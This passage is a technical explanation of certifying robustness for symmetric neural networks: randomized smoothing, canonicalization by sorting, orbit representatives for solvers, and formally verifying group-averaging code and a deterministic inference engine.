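for every group element g and every x′ within distance ε of x. Here d_out measures the difference between two outputs. If f is equivariant, g⁻¹f(gx′) equals f(x′), so the condition reduces to ordinary robustness. A designer can therefore use any existing certificate, and it automatically covers the transformed inputs too.

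Renumbering a graph's nodes can change many entries in its table of connections, although the graph stays the same. The graph edit distance ignores the numbering and counts the fewest edges one has to add or remove to make two graphs match. Deciding whether this distance is below a given limit is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for all graphs. But if a network is equivariant to renumbering, a certificate for up to five changed table entries also covers every graph within an edit distance of five, without computing the distance.

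For architectures without their own certificate, Schuchardt and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the results, for example by majority vote. The noise must respect the symmetry, as Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions does for rotations and reorderings. Smoothed versions of PointNet and DGCNN each classified more than 80% of 3D shapes correctly, but DGCNN had much larger provable robustness.

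They also certified a model that predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule. For displacements of up to 2 femtometers, far less than the size of an atom, the average bound on the change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average error. All the smoothing guarantees hold only with high probability, because the program estimates the combined result from a sample of noisy copies.

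The definition also assumes that the task has the symmetry. If a digit classifier is invariant to half turns, a certificate at a correctly labeled 6 also guarantees that the classifier mislabels a 9 of the same shape.

### Checking one representative per orbit

Suppose a network takes ten numbers between 0 and 1 and ignores their order, and a solver has to prove that the network's output never exceeds some limit. Sorting an input doesn't change the output, so the solver needs to check only inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x₁₀. These nine constraints reduce the volume of the region by a factor of 10! = 3,628,800. The running time may not fall by the same factor, because it depends on how many cases the solver has to distinguish.

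For a solver to check only sorted inputs, the region must contain every reordering of its members. A small box around (0.2, 0.9) contains (0.25, 0.85) but not (0.85, 0.25), so it doesn't meet this condition. A small box around (0.9, 0.2) may contain no inputs in increasing order, in which case the solver would check nothing. A certificate for one such box still extends to its reordered copies.

Canonicalization complicates robustness certification. The full model is F(x) = f(c(x)), where c is the canonicalizer and f the network. A radius certified for f at c(x) also holds for F at x if c never increases distances, as when it sorts numbers or takes an absolute value, but may not otherwise.

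A certified radius for f does not carry over to the canonicalized network if the canonicalization c is discontinuous. In the earlier example of sorting (0, 1) and (0.001, 0) by first coordinate, a movement of 0.002 changed the network's input by about 1.4, which is outside a certified radius of 0.1 for f.

F can still be certified, though its radius may be smaller than f's. As long as the order of the points stays the same, sorting applies one fixed reordering, which preserves distances. If the smallest gap between first coordinates is γ, only a perturbation of size at least γ/√2 can close it. F therefore has a certified radius equal to the smaller of f's radius and γ/√2. For these two points this radius is only about 0.0007, but for (0, 1) and (3, 0), γ/√2 is about 2.1, so F keeps the full radius of 0.1. Randomized smoothing of the whole model F avoids the problem because it also works for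 discontinuous models, but it requires running the network many times.

### The small part that needs a proof

With canonicalization or group averaging, the network may have billions of weights, but the guarantee depends on only a little code. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, could verify most of it:

- **The group list.** The listed transformations must really form a group. For the 24 orderings of four options, a program can check this by trying all 576 compositions.
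- **The canonicalizer.** For sorting, one has to prove that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. The comparison must also never treat two different items as equal. A program that ignores capital letters may leave "US" and "us" in the order in which the user typed them.
- **The averaging code.** It must undo each transformation with the right inverse. If the code applies g instead of g⁻¹, a test with two options will not reveal the error, because a swap is its own inverse. With four options, a rotation by one place must be undone by a rotation by three.

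Canonicalization also needs a deterministic inference engine. Qin and colleagues have proved, under stated assumptions, that Vosti is deterministic. They used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to show that scheduling and the reuse of stored results never change a request's scores. They used Z3, an automatic solver, to show that the GPU routines perform the same operations in the same order whatever else is in the batch.

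The proof does not cover the compiler that translates the GPU routines, or whether the statements in its two halves match. The guarantee can hold even if the scores are wrong. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

Qin and colleagues do not consider reordered prompts, so a complete proof of order invariance would have to add a verified sorting step. The parser is harder to include because there is no formal definition of what the user meant as an option in free text, so there is no specification to prove the parser correct against.
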